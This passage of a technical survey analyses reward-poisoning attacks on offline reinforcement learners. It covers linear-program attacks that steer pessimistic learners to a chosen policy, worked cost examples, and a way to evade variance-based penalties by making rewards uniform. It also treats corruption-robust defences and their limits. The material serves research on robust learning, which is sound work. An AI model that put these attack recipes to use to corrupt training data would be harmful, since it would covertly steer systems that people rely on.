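$T$ is the number of entries in the dataset, and $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of entries for any state-action pair. $\Delta$ measures how bad the target policy looks on the clean data. It is the largest amount, over all states, by which the learner values some other action above the target action, plus $\varepsilon$. When the budget limits only the largest single change, neither bound depends on $T$, so an attacker who can alter every entry needs no larger changes for a million entries than for a thousand.

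Ma and colleagues ran the attack in two grid worlds where an agent walks to a goal. The attack changed the agent's route in the first and its goal in the second. The edits came to 12% of the original rewards in the first and 3% in the second, measured by Euclidean length ($\alpha=2$). They also attacked a controller that learned from 400 recorded steps to drive a simulated vehicle to a fixed point. Edits of 0.6%, or a typical change of about 0.04 to rewards with a typical size of 5.6, made the controller drive the vehicle to a point one unit away.

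A count-based penalty would probably not have helped in the grid worlds. The data there contain exactly one entry for each state and action, so the penalty would reduce every reward by the same amount. In these tasks, that lowers the value of all policies equally, and the target policy still has the highest value. If the learner also clipped its values at zero, as Jin and colleagues' algorithm does, the policies could tie instead. Without clipping, the penalty can change the outcome only when some actions have more entries than others.

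### Winning in every plausible environment

Wu and colleagues study several agents that learn from one shared record, such as autonomous vehicles in the same traffic. The best action for one agent can depend on what the others do, and the attacker cannot be sure what they will do. The attacker therefore aims for a dominant strategy equilibrium, in which each agent's target action is its best choice whatever the others choose. In their example, two agents each pick action 1 or action 2. If the other agent picks action 1, an agent gets a reward of 3 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. If the other picks action 2, the rewards are 1 and 0. Action 1 is better either way, so an agent doesn't have to predict what the other will do. The attacker only has to assume that agents avoid actions that are worse in every case.

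With one agent, a dominant strategy is just the best action in each state, because there are no other agents' choices to account for. The rest of the argument works the same way. The formulas below are for this single-agent version.

The attacker also does not know how cautious the learner is or which algorithm it runs. Wu and colleagues handle this with the plausible set, which contains every environment that fits the data within the learner's confidence intervals. In each one, the average reward for a state and action is within $\rho^R(s,a)$ of the recorded average, and the transition probabilities differ from the recorded frequencies by at most $\rho^P(s,a)$ in total. In the standard version, both widths shrink as one over the square root of the number of entries. The attacker edits the rewards until the target policy is the only best policy in all of these environments.

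This covers pessimistic learners because calculating cautiously is the same as calculating normally for a slightly worse environment. A learner that subtracts 0.1 from an action's average reward acts like a point-estimate learner in an environment where that action's true average reward is 0.1 lower. If the attacker has allowed for an error of at least 0.1 in that reward, this environment is already in the plausible set, and the target policy is best there too. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues prove this for a family of algorithms that generalises the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues. The family also includes optimistic learners, which add the penalty instead of subtracting it.

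There are infinitely many plausible environments, but the attacker doesn't have to check them one by one. It is enough to find the lowest and highest value that any of them gives to each state and action, supposing that the agent follows the target policy afterwards. At the last step these are simply the two ends of the reward interval. The attacker then works backwards through the earlier steps:

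$$\underline Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)-\rho^R_h(s,a)+\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\underline Q_{h+1}\big(s',\pi^\dagger_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

$$\overline Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\rho^R_h(s,a)+\max_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\overline Q_{h+1}\big(s',\pi^\dagger_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

Here $\hat r_h$ is the average edited reward at step $h$, and $P$ ranges over the plausible transition probabilities after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The attack is certain to work if, for every step, state and rival action $a$,

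$$\underline Q_h\big(s,\pi^\dagger_h(s)\big)\ \ge\ \overline Q_h(s,a)+\iota$$

The target action must beat every rival by a margin $\iota$ even when the target is as bad as the data allow and the rival is as good as the data allow.

This condition is stricter than an attacker would need to fool only a pessimistic learner, because it lowers the estimate for the target and raises the estimates for the rivals, whereas a pessimistic learner lowers both. The attacker has to meet the stricter condition because it doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses.

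### The attack as a linear program

The attacker now looks for the reward edits with the smallest total size that meet this condition. The average rewards are linear in the individual rewards. The minimum and maximum over transition probabilities are themselves small linear programs, and Wu and colleagues replace each one with its dual, an equivalent problem that fits inside the larger one. The whole attack becomes a single linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

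The conversion relies on the widths $\rho^R$ and $\rho^P$ being constants, which holds because they depend only on the counts. The learner's pessimism therefore adds a fixed term to the attacker's problem, which the attacker can calculate in advance and account for.

One program for the whole task can be very large. Wu and colleagues also describe a greedy version, which solves a separate small program for each state at each step, starting from the last step. It produces a valid attack whenever the data meet their condition on sample sizes, but it may change the rewards more than necessary.

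### The cost with two actions

The extra reward change that pessimism requires of the attacker is easy to work out with one state and one step. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action with $n$ entries. Action A has an average reward of 0.8 from 400 entries, so its penalty is 0.05. Action B has an average of 0.5 from 100 entries, so its penalty is 0.1. The attacker wants B to score 0.05 higher than A while keeping the sum of all reward changes as small as possible.

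To shift B's average reward by a given amount, the attacker must change the rewards by a total of 100 times that amount, compared with 400 times for A. The attacker therefore raises B's average first and lowers A's only if B's reaches the maximum of 1.

- **Point-estimate learner.** B's average has to reach 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. That is a rise of 0.35, and 100 × 0.35 = 35.
- **Lower-bound learner.** A's lower confidence bound is 0.75, so B's has to reach 0.8. Before the penalty, B's average must be 0.9. That is a rise of 0.4, which costs 40.
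- **Every learner in the plausible set.** A's upper bound is 0.85, so B's lower bound has to reach 0.9. B's average must be 1, a rise of 0.5, which costs 50.

If every reward is either 0 or 1, the attacker has to change 35, 40 or 50 of B's zeros to ones, which is 7%, 8% or 10% of the dataset.

Now suppose B has only 4 entries, so that its penalty is 0.5. The point-estimate learner ignores the count, so the same rise of 0.35 still works and takes a total change of only 4 × 0.35 = 1.4. Against the lower-bound learner, raising all four entries to 1 takes a change of 2 and still leaves B's lower confidence bound at 0.5. The attacker must therefore also bring A's bound down to 0.45 by lowering its average from 0.8 to 0.5. This adds 400 × 0.3 = 120, for a total of 122. To cover the whole plausible set, the attacker must lower A's average to 0.4 instead, for a total of 162.

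The table adds two more cases with the same averages.

| Entries for A | Entries for B | Point-estimate learner | Lower-bound learner | Every learner in the plausible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 1.4 | 122 | 162 |
| 400 | 100 | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 3,500 | 3,550 | 3,650 |
| 100 | 400 | 35 | 30 | 50 |

Using lower bounds multiplies the total reward change needed to promote B by 87 when B has 4 entries, but increases it by only 14% when B has 100. With a hundred times as much data for both actions, the increase is 1.4%. Without pessimism, the required change grows in proportion to B's number of entries, $n_B$. Pessimism adds $n_B(1/\sqrt{n_B}-1/\sqrt{n_A})$ as long as B stays below the maximum, and this is never more than $\sqrt{n_B}$. On a large dataset that covers both actions well, pessimism therefore increases the required change by only a very small percentage.

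In the last row, pessimism makes the attack easier. The better action is now the rarer one, so the penalty already counts against it, and the attacker has to lower its average by only 0.3 instead of 0.35. This case matters because people use offline learning to find actions that are better than common practice. The penalty gives some help to an attacker who wants to keep the learner on a common but mediocre action.

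The penalty's protection in the first row also depends on a range check that rejects rewards above 1. Without that limit, the attacker could fool the lower-bound learner by changing only B's four entries to raise their average to 1.3. The total change would be 3.2 instead of 122.

The result changes again if the budget limits the largest change to any single reward. Suppose every recorded reward for A is 0.8 and every one for B is 0.5. Under this budget, the attacker can shift every entry, lowering A's and raising B's. Changes of 0.175 are enough against the point-estimate learner. When B has 4 entries, the lower-bound learner requires changes of 0.4, a little over twice as much. The 87-fold increase came from having to edit hundreds of A's entries, and this budget doesn't limit how many entries the attacker can edit.

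### Why the penalty doesn't respond to edits

A count-based penalty depends only on how scarce the data are, so it does not change when someone edits the rewards. No learner can avoid all loss once its data have been corrupted, so a successful attack does not by itself show a flaw in pessimism. The weakness is that the standard penalty lowers the learner's estimates least where data are plentiful, and so adds least there to the amount by which an attacker must change the rewards.

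Some pessimistic learners scale their penalty by how much the recorded outcomes vary. Tampering with the rewards may not increase this penalty. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a point-estimate learner with no limit on rewards, there is always a smallest successful attack that shifts every reward for a given state and action by the same amount. Such a shift leaves the variance of those rewards unchanged.

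An attacker can probably do better still by making the rewards more uniform, though this is an inference from the arithmetic and neither paper tests it. In the case with 400 entries for A and 100 for B, suppose all the original rewards are 0 or 1 and the penalty is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. B's standard deviation is 0.5, so its penalty is 0.05, and A's penalty is 0.02. When the budget counts the total of all changes, raising any of B's entries by the same amount uses the same share of it, so the attacker can raise only the zeros. Raising each of B's 50 zeros to 0.69 uses 34.5 of the budget and lifts the average to about 0.845. It also brings the entries closer together, which reduces B's penalty to about 0.015. B's lower confidence bound is now 0.83, which exceeds A's 0.78 by the required 0.05.

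An attacker needs 35 to fool a learner with no pessimism and slightly less to fool this pessimistic one. If B's penalty had stayed at 0.05, the attacker would have needed 38.

This example favours the attacker. Rewards of 0.69 would stand out in a dataset of zeros and ones, and an attacker who could write only zeros and ones would need 37 edits. Variance-based penalties also usually include a second term that depends only on the count, so the penalty would not vanish even if all the rewards were identical. But the variance gives the learner no way to detect a false reward that agrees with its neighbours.

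### How much data the attack needs

If the plausible set is too large, no edits within the legal range can make the target policy best everywhere in that set. Wu and colleagues use the most extreme attack to find a condition that guarantees the attacker can succeed. If legal rewards run from $-b$ to $b$, this attack gives every target action a reward of $b$ and every other action $-b$.

Suppose the reward intervals all have width $\rho$ on each side. Over $H$ steps, the target policy is worth at least $H(b-\rho)$ in every plausible environment. An agent that takes a rival action first can get at most $-b+\rho$ for it, then at most $b$ at each of the remaining $H-1$ steps. Subtracting one from the other leaves $2b-(H+1)\rho$, so the attack is feasible whenever

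$$\iota \le 2b-(H+1)\rho$$

When the widths differ, the condition has to hold for every state, action and step. With the usual formula for the widths and a very small margin, it comes to about

$$N \ \ge\ (H+1)^2\,\log\frac{H|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}$$

entries for each state and action at each step, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the probability that the intervals fail. This can be a lot of data. For 20 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.01$, it is about 6,000 entries for each combination, or 48 million in all.

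The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the two-action example shows. When B has 4 entries, its width of 0.5 violates the condition, but the attack of size 162 still works because A's interval is so narrow. When B has only one entry, the lack of data gives complete protection against an attack on the whole plausible set, which has to work on every learner. B's width is then 1, so even a perfect reward leaves its lower bound at 0, while A's upper bound cannot go below 0.05.

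Wu and colleagues also assume full coverage, meaning that the dataset contains every state and every combination of actions at every step. They show that this assumption is necessary if the attack has to work on all learners. An unrecorded action could have the highest allowed reward, so an optimistic learner might choose it no matter what the attacker wrote in the dataset.

But a pessimistic learner rejects unrecorded rivals by itself, so an attacker who knows that the victim is pessimistic should be able to succeed with less than full coverage. The data still have to cover the target policy well, but the attacker only has to make that policy look better than the rivals the learner might otherwise choose. Full coverage is a condition of the general theorem, and it offers a pessimistic learner less protection than it first seems to.

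Full coverage also explains why this result does not contradict the guarantee from Li and colleagues. If the data contain every action in every state, every policy is supported, so staying within the data rules out no policies. Their guarantee against arbitrary rewards instead needs a dataset in which every supported policy is good.

### What the attack costs

Even the extreme attack changes each reward by at most $2b$, so with one agent the total change is at most $2b\,N_{\max}H|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$, where $N_{\max}$ is the largest count for any state and action. The smallest successful attack can require no changes if the target policy already outperforms every other policy in every plausible environment.

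For a lower bound, Wu and colleagues define a dominance gap. It is the amount by which the attacker would have to raise the target action's average reward to beat the best rival:

$$d(s)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_{a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)}\big[\hat r(s,a)+\rho^R(s,a)\big]-\big[\hat r(s,\pi^\dagger(s))-\rho^R(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\big]+\iota\Big\}$$

The averages here come from the original data. The attack's cost is at least the sum of these gaps at the last step, multiplied by the smallest count at that step. In the two-action example with 100 entries for B, the gap is 0.85 − 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.5, and the bound is 50, which equals the true cost. With 4 entries for B, the bound is only 3.6, while the true cost is 162. The bound is too low because it multiplies the gap by B's small count and leaves out the maximum reward, which forces the attacker to edit A.

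Several agents can make the attack far more expensive. The target action has to be best against every combination of actions by the others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wu and colleagues construct datasets on which the cost is at least

$$H\,|\mathcal S|\,N_{\min}\;n\,|\mathcal A_1|^{\,n-1}\,(2b+2\rho+\iota)$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $|\mathcal A_1|$ is the number of actions that each one has. With ten agents and five actions each, the factor $|\mathcal A_1|^{n-1}$ is almost two million. With one agent it is 1, so this expense gives no protection to an ordinary offline learner.

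The attacker needs this much poisoning because it assumes so little about how the agents reason. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) sets up a linear program for the less demanding goal of creating a unique Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's action is best given what the others actually do. For a single agent, the two goals are the same.

### What the attacker has to know

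Both attacks require the original dataset, because the attacker needs its counts to calculate the extra penalty and its averages to work out how far to shift each average. Ma and colleagues' program also requires the attacker to know how the learner forms its estimates.

Wu and colleagues relax this second requirement, but their attacker still has to choose confidence intervals at least as wide as the learner's penalty. The attack can fail if the guess is too low. In the example with 100 entries for B, an attacker who expects a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ can beat a lower-bound learner by changing rewards by a total of 40. If the learner instead uses $2/\sqrt{n}$, A and B tie with lower confidence bounds of 0.7.

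Guessing high is safer for the attacker but requires a larger attack budget. An attacker who covers the whole plausible set for $2/\sqrt{n}$ has to raise B to 1 and lower A by 0.15, which takes a budget of 110. An attacker who knew the victim was a lower-bound learner with that penalty would need only 45. Keeping the algorithm and its settings secret can therefore more than double the required budget in this case, although a determined attacker could still meet it.

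The theorem is also proved only for learners whose choices are optimal for some environment in the plausible set. Pessimistic value iteration with finite states meets this condition when the intervals are wide enough. CQL, IQL and ensembles of neural networks are not guaranteed to meet it, and only experiments can show whether an attacker can steer them.

Wu and colleagues work through two small games with 16 recorded episodes each. In one, the attacker wants one of two suspects to confess and the other not to, on two occasions. The edits to the rewards total about 82, and each reward can range from −12 to 12. In the other, the attacker wants to discourage two agents from volunteering for a shared benefit, with edits of about 10. In both cases they calculate the false rewards but don't train any learners, relying on the theory to predict what learners would do.

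The games are also not a hard test for the attacker. In the volunteering game, the reward intervals have zero width, so the victims rely on point estimates of the rewards. In the game with the suspects, the widths are 0.1 for a few joint actions and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues chose these values by hand. The usual formula would give much wider intervals for so little data. With $\delta=0.01$, their condition would require about 70 entries for each state and joint action, but the 16 episodes supply an average of four for each joint action at the first step.

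## The case for a larger penalty that allows for corruption

The guarantee that Jin and colleagues proved for pessimistic value iteration holds as long as the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action. The usual penalty is large enough for random noise, but edited rewards add a second error that it doesn't cover. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) keep the method and enlarge the penalty until it covers both errors. They also work out how much damage is unavoidable for any learner, and prove that in general the learner must be given the amount of data an attacker may have changed.

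### An attacker who controls a share of the data

In their contamination model, an attacker reads an entire clean dataset of $N$ tuples and replaces any $\varepsilon N$ of them with tuples of the attacker's choice. The replacements may include false states, actions and next states as well as false rewards. The attack budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of tuples changed. Reward poisoning is a special case, so a defence that works in this model also works against an attacker who changes only the rewards in that share of the tuples.

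Zhang and colleagues describe each state-action pair by $d$ known numbers, called features, and assume that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of them. The easiest case to follow is the tabular one, where there are $S$ states and $A$ actions and each pair has its own feature, so $d = SA$.

The attacker does the most harm by concentrating the edits on one state-action pair. At least one of the $SA$ pairs accounts for no more than $1/SA$ of the data. If the attacker makes all $\varepsilon N$ edits to that pair, they can shift its average reward by up to $SA\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 pairs and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the shift is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, the whole reward range. In a dataset of 10,000 entries, that takes 100 edits.

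Suppose the learner sees that this rare pair's average is higher than a rival's by $SA\varepsilon/2$. The rare pair may be better by that amount, or the attacker may have raised its average by $SA\varepsilon$, in which case it is worse by $SA\varepsilon/2$. The data look the same in both cases, so whichever one the learner assumes, it loses $SA\varepsilon/2$ per step if the other is true. In the tasks that Zhang and colleagues construct for the proof, the agent can repeat its choice for most of the $H$ steps, so the total loss is on the order of $HSA\varepsilon$, or $Hd\varepsilon$ in general. Any algorithm suffers a loss of this order on at least one of two such tasks, with probability at least 1/4.

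No penalty of any size can beat this lower bound, even if the attacker edits only rewards. The attacker needs to know how often each pair is sampled but doesn't need to see the dataset. The learner can't avoid the bound by choosing in advance how to spread the data over the pairs, because some pair will still be the rarest.

The number of pairs matters because the learner has to estimate a separate average for each one, while the attacker can target just one. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with standard results in robust statistics, where the unavoidable error does not grow with the number of dimensions.

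### Robust least-squares value iteration

Their algorithm follows the same backward pass as pessimistic value iteration:

1. Split the data at random into $H$ parts, one for each step of the task. This keeps the data for each step independent of the value estimates for the next one.
2. Start at the last step. For every entry, add the recorded reward to the estimated value of the recorded next state.
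3. Fit a linear function of the features to these sums by robust least squares, a form of regression whose error stays limited when a share $\varepsilon$ of its inputs is false.
4. Subtract the larger penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$, then clip the result, pick the actions and move back one step as before.

The penalty is the main change that protects against reward poisoning, and the robust regression in step 3 matters less. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary least squares already meets their requirement when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a range check can provide much of the same protection.

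### Why full coverage needs no penalty

Let $\xi$ measure how well the data cover the worst-covered direction in the features. In the tabular case, this is the share of the data that belongs to the rarest pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm with no penalty at all falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{(\sigma+H)\sqrt{H^3\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}}{\xi\sqrt N}+\frac{(\sigma+H)H^2}{\xi}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

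where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ is some power of $d$, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The first term goes to zero as the dataset grows. The second does not depend on $N$, so part of the gap remains even with infinite data.

Pessimism protects a learner from estimates that could be very wrong, and full coverage rules out such estimates. If the attacker edits only rewards and keeps them between 0 and 1, no state-action pair's average reward can move by more than $\varepsilon/\xi$. A learner that simply picks the highest estimates then loses at most $2H$ times the largest error. Suppose two actions each make up half of the data and the attacker can edit 5% of the entries. However the attacker divides the edits, the difference between the two averages changes by at most 0.1, so the learner loses at most 0.1. Pessimism would make no difference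 here, because both actions would get the same penalty.

Full coverage protects the learner here, even though Wu and colleagues needed it for their attack to succeed. The results differ because their attacker could make as many edits as the target policy required, whereas this one can change only a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. When the dataset is well covered and $\varepsilon$ is small, the attacker can promote only policies that are almost as good as the best one.

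The guarantee is useful only if the attacker changes a very small share of the entries. Since $\xi$ is at most $1/d$, the second term is at least of order $H^3 d\varepsilon$, which is $H^2$ times the lower bound. With 10 steps and 100 equally common pairs, and ignoring constants, this term is below the largest possible return of 10 only if the attacker changes fewer than one entry in 10,000. The true damage in this example could be up to a hundred times smaller than the bound.

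### The penalty under partial coverage

Most offline datasets leave gaps, and then the learner does need pessimism. Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by a number $\kappa$, which in the tabular case is Rashidinejad and colleagues' constant $C$, the largest factor by which a policy visits some pair more often than the data source does. Leaving out constants and the part that shrinks with more data, the tabular penalty is

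$$\Gamma(s,a)\approx H\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\nu(s,a)}}$$

where $\nu(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the data. The full formula also adds roughly $\varepsilon$ to $\nu$, so that the penalty levels off at about $H$ for an action that never occurs.

The usual penalty is about $H/\sqrt{N\nu(s,a)}$. The new penalty is therefore $\sqrt{\varepsilon N}$ times as large, where $\varepsilon N$ is the number of edits it allows for. With a million entries and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5%, this factor is about 71.

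The larger penalty makes a difference when the attacker promotes a rare action. Suppose a one-step task has a dataset of a million entries with rewards of 0 or 1. Action A has 990,000 entries, with an average reward of 0.8. Action B has 10,000, with a true average of 0.45. The attacker changes 5,000 of B's zeros to ones, which is 0.5% of the dataset, and B's average rises to 0.95. A typical penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ for an action with $n$ entries lowers A's estimate by 0.001 and B's by 0.01, so the learner picks B and loses 0.35 in average reward. With the larger penalty, A's lower confidence bound is about 0.73 and B's is 0.24, so the learner picks A.

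The larger penalty makes no difference when the promoted action is as common as the better one. In the earlier example with 1,000 entries for each action, the attacker edited 13% of the dataset. The larger penalty is about 0.51 for both actions, so the learner still picks the worse one. The guarantee still holds because it allows a loss of up to twice the penalty, which here permits either choice. Like the usual penalty, the larger one depends only on how common an action is, so it is the same whether the rewards are true or false.

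The guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy that the data cover, whether or not it is the best one. The shortfall is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{(\sigma+H)\sqrt{H^3\kappa\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}}{\sqrt N}+\big((\sigma+H)H+H^2\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon}\right)$$

The second term again remains with infinite data, and it now grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so cutting the attacker's share to a quarter of its size only halves the term. For a task with 10 steps, 100 features and $\kappa = 2$, the term stays below the largest possible return only if $\varepsilon$ is under one in two million, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore shows that a large enough penalty restores the guarantee in principle, but it offers little assurance for a realistic dataset.

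Earlier work on online learning used a tighter penalty for the tabular case, $H\varepsilon/\nu(s,a)$. In a one-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, this equals $\varepsilon/\nu$, the most that reward edits can shift an average. For action A it is 0.005 instead of 0.071. For action B it is 0.5, which lowers the poisoned average from 0.95 to 0.45, B's true value.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the looser penalty because the tighter one breaks down when the data barely cover some combination of features. They simulated both with three features, a million entries and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%. The tighter penalty followed the largest possible error closely when coverage was good, but rose steeply as coverage of one direction thinned. The looser penalty was too large when coverage was good, but stayed bounded as it thinned.

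### Why the learner has to know whether there was an attack

Both penalties contain $\varepsilon$, so someone has to supply it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, using a one-step task with two actions. Action 1 makes up a share $p$ of the data and has an average recorded reward of $\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{2p}$. Action 2 makes up the rest and averages $\frac12$. Two histories could have produced this record:

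- Nobody edited the data, and action 1 really is better by $\frac{\varepsilon}{2p}$.
- Action 1's true average is $\frac12-\frac{\varepsilon}{2p}$, and an attacker changed $\varepsilon N$ of its zeros to ones.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 entries, with $p$ at 5% and $\varepsilon$ at 1%. Action 1 has 500 entries, of which 300 are ones, so its average is 0.6. Either these entries are uncorrupted, or only 200 were originally ones, for a true average of 0.4, and the attacker changed 100 zeros to ones.

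A learner that always finds the best covered policy when the data are clean and plentiful has to pick action 1 in the first history, because that dataset is clean. With the same choice in the second history, it loses $\frac{\varepsilon}{2p}$, which is 0.1 with these numbers. The loss grows as action 1 becomes rarer. If $p$ equals $\varepsilon$, all 100 of action 1's entries are ones, and its true average is either 1 or 0. The loss is then 1/2, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Zhang and colleagues show that, allowing for the randomness of sampling, the two histories are indistinguishable with probability at least 1/4.

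The second history would be an easy problem if the learner knew about the attack. The best action makes up 99% of the data, and the learner would choose it and lose nothing. The learner may even know that any attacker changed exactly 1% of the entries, but it doesn't know whether an attack took place.

Both actions occur in this dataset, so "full coverage" must mean more than every action appearing in the data. If $p$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, the loss of $\frac{\varepsilon}{2p}$ is small, which is consistent with the full-coverage result. The impossibility matters for actions whose share of the data is about as small as the attacker's budget. An online learner could avoid the problem by trying both actions equally often, so that the attacker has no rare action on which to concentrate the edits.

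### Guessing the share of edited data

The million-entry example shows the effect of a wrong guess. B's recorded average is 0.95, which is either its true average or one the attacker raised from 0.45. The table uses the penalty $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\nu}$ and leaves out the usual penalty, which is at most 0.01.

| Assumed $\varepsilon$ | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B | Choice | Loss if the data are clean | Loss if the attacker edited 0.5% |
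|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | B | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.85 | B | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.63 | A | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.73 | 0.24 | A | 0.15 | 0 |

If the guess for $\varepsilon$ is too low, the learner remains open to the attack. A guess that is too high makes it give up a real improvement that is rare in the data, such as a new treatment that only a few doctors have tried. If the guess is high enough, the learner picks the action recorded most often, as it would with any very large penalty. Assuming four times the true $\varepsilon$ doubles the term in the guarantee that remains with infinite data.

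Could the learner estimate $\varepsilon$ from the data? Statisticians have studied the same problem for a single average. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, consider measurements that follow a bell curve, except for a share $\varepsilon$ of at most 5% that could come from anywhere. They note that the data do not determine $\varepsilon$. If it is known, a confidence interval of width around $1/\sqrt n+\varepsilon$ is enough for $n$ measurements. If it is unknown, the best possible width is of order

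$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

The first term applies even when every measurement is genuine. Halving it takes $n^4$ measurements instead of $n$, so someone with a million would need $10^{24}$. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar term for averages of many quantities at once and gives evidence that efficient algorithms can't achieve even this width.

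The median can be computed without knowing $\varepsilon$, and its error is still about $1/\sqrt n+\varepsilon$. This helps to explain the difference between the two guarantees of Zhang and colleagues. With full coverage, the learner only needs good estimates, which robust methods can supply without $\varepsilon$, but with partial coverage it also needs a bound on each estimate's error.

Rewards of 0 or 1 are even harder to handle. Luo and Gao's interval uses the shape of the bell curve to limit how far the false measurements can have moved the centre. Zeros and ones have no such shape, so a list altered by an attacker can look like clean data with a different average.

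A defender therefore needs information from outside the dataset. If they can check rewards against a trusted source, they can audit a random sample to get an upper limit on $\varepsilon$. Finding no false rewards among 300 randomly chosen entries gives 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below about 1%. An attacker could still have rewritten every reward for an action that makes up less than 1% of the data.

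### When there are more features than data

A penalty on every state and action can also become too large to be useful. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with more features than recorded runs, where only $s$ of the $d$ features affect the rewards and transitions. The bounds of Zhang and colleagues grow with $d$ and become useless there. The learner doesn't know which features are relevant, so it can't calculate the penalty from those alone. For each state and action, it has to allow for the worst set of $2s$ features, because the estimate and the truth may involve different sets of $s$ features.

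Suppose $s$ is 5 and each of 1,000 features is on or off with equal probability. In any fixed set of ten features, an average of five are on across states and actions. But almost every state and action has some set of ten that are all on, so the penalty has to be set as if ten were on everywhere. With the usual settings, the resulting excess in the bound grows with $\sqrt N$, so more data make the guarantee worse. Tran and colleagues call this over-pessimism. They show that the standard proof fails, which is weaker than showing that the algorithm performs badly.

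The alternative is an actor-critic method, in which a critic evaluates the current policy and an actor then adjusts it. Value iteration estimates values first and then picks actions, so it tends to pick actions whose penalties are too small. Every state and action therefore needs a large enough penalty of its own. The actor-critic method fixes the policy first. The critic then finds the lowest starting value for that policy that fits the data within a set tolerance, so only this one estimate has to be cautious.

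With enough data, the loss is of order $H^3\sqrt{s\kappa\varepsilon}$, compared with $H^3\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon}$ for the method of Zhang and colleagues in the same setting. When only ten of 10,000 features matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller. But it relies on a regression method that is too slow for large problems. A faster one replaces $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which is 0.32 instead of 0.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Even with the faster method, Tran and colleagues know of no efficient way to carry out the critic's search. The tolerance depends on $\varepsilon$, so this learner too needs an estimate of the corruption level as an input.

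### Later improvements

*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) improves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It reduces the remaining loss from order $d^{3/2}\sqrt\varepsilon$ to order $d^3\varepsilon$ by adding the assumption that no feature vector is too short. The new bound is smaller only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^3$, or 0.1% for ten features. The paper's coverage condition also becomes full coverage once one player's policy is fixed, so the result doesn't directly improve the guarantee for a single learner with partial coverage.

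Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, also obtain a loss proportional to the amount of corruption, by giving less weight to uncertain data points. They assume that the data cover the whole task well and that the learner knows the total corruption. They leave the case of unknown corruption open. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues as a component, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still relies on their guarantee for robust regression.

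The gap that remains with infinite data can disappear if the learner knows which source supplied each entry. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a share $\alpha$ of the sources, fewer than half, may send anything, while the rest report honestly about the same environment. For each quantity, their method calculates a confidence interval from each source's data, finds the largest group of sources whose intervals all overlap, and averages that group. To be included, a dishonest source has to stay close to the honest averages, which move closer together as each source sends more data.

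Suppose 100 hospitals each supply 10,000 rewards for the same action, and ten of the hospitals are dishonest. Ignoring constants, the error is about 0.003 times the noise in a single reward. Without labels showing which hospital supplied each reward, it would be about 0.1 times the noise. Chen and colleagues build a version of pessimistic value iteration on this estimate, with a matching penalty. The learner still has to know $\alpha$, and the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker can change a few rewards at every hospital, because then no source is honest.

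## Does the data contain a bad policy to steer towards?

A pessimistic learner stays within the data, so an attacker who edits only the rewards can push it no lower than the worst policy that the data support. If even that policy is good, as positive data bias requires, staying within the data is enough to protect the learner. If some supported policies are bad, the attacker can choose which of them to steer the learner towards. Xu and colleagues built an attack that looks for these bad policies without knowing which algorithm the victim uses. With its budget set by the same rule in both cases, the attack cut one learner's score by 60% on one dataset and another learner's by 11% on a different dataset.

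### What the attacker assumes about the learner

No attack can work on every conceivable algorithm, because a victim could ignore the rewards and always output the same good policy. Xu and colleagues therefore consider only learners that make good use of the rewards. Let $\Pi_\mu$ be the set of supported policies and $J_r(\pi)$ the expected discounted total of the reward $r$ under policy $\pi$. They assume that a learner trained on data with reward $r$ returns a supported policy $\hat\pi$ with

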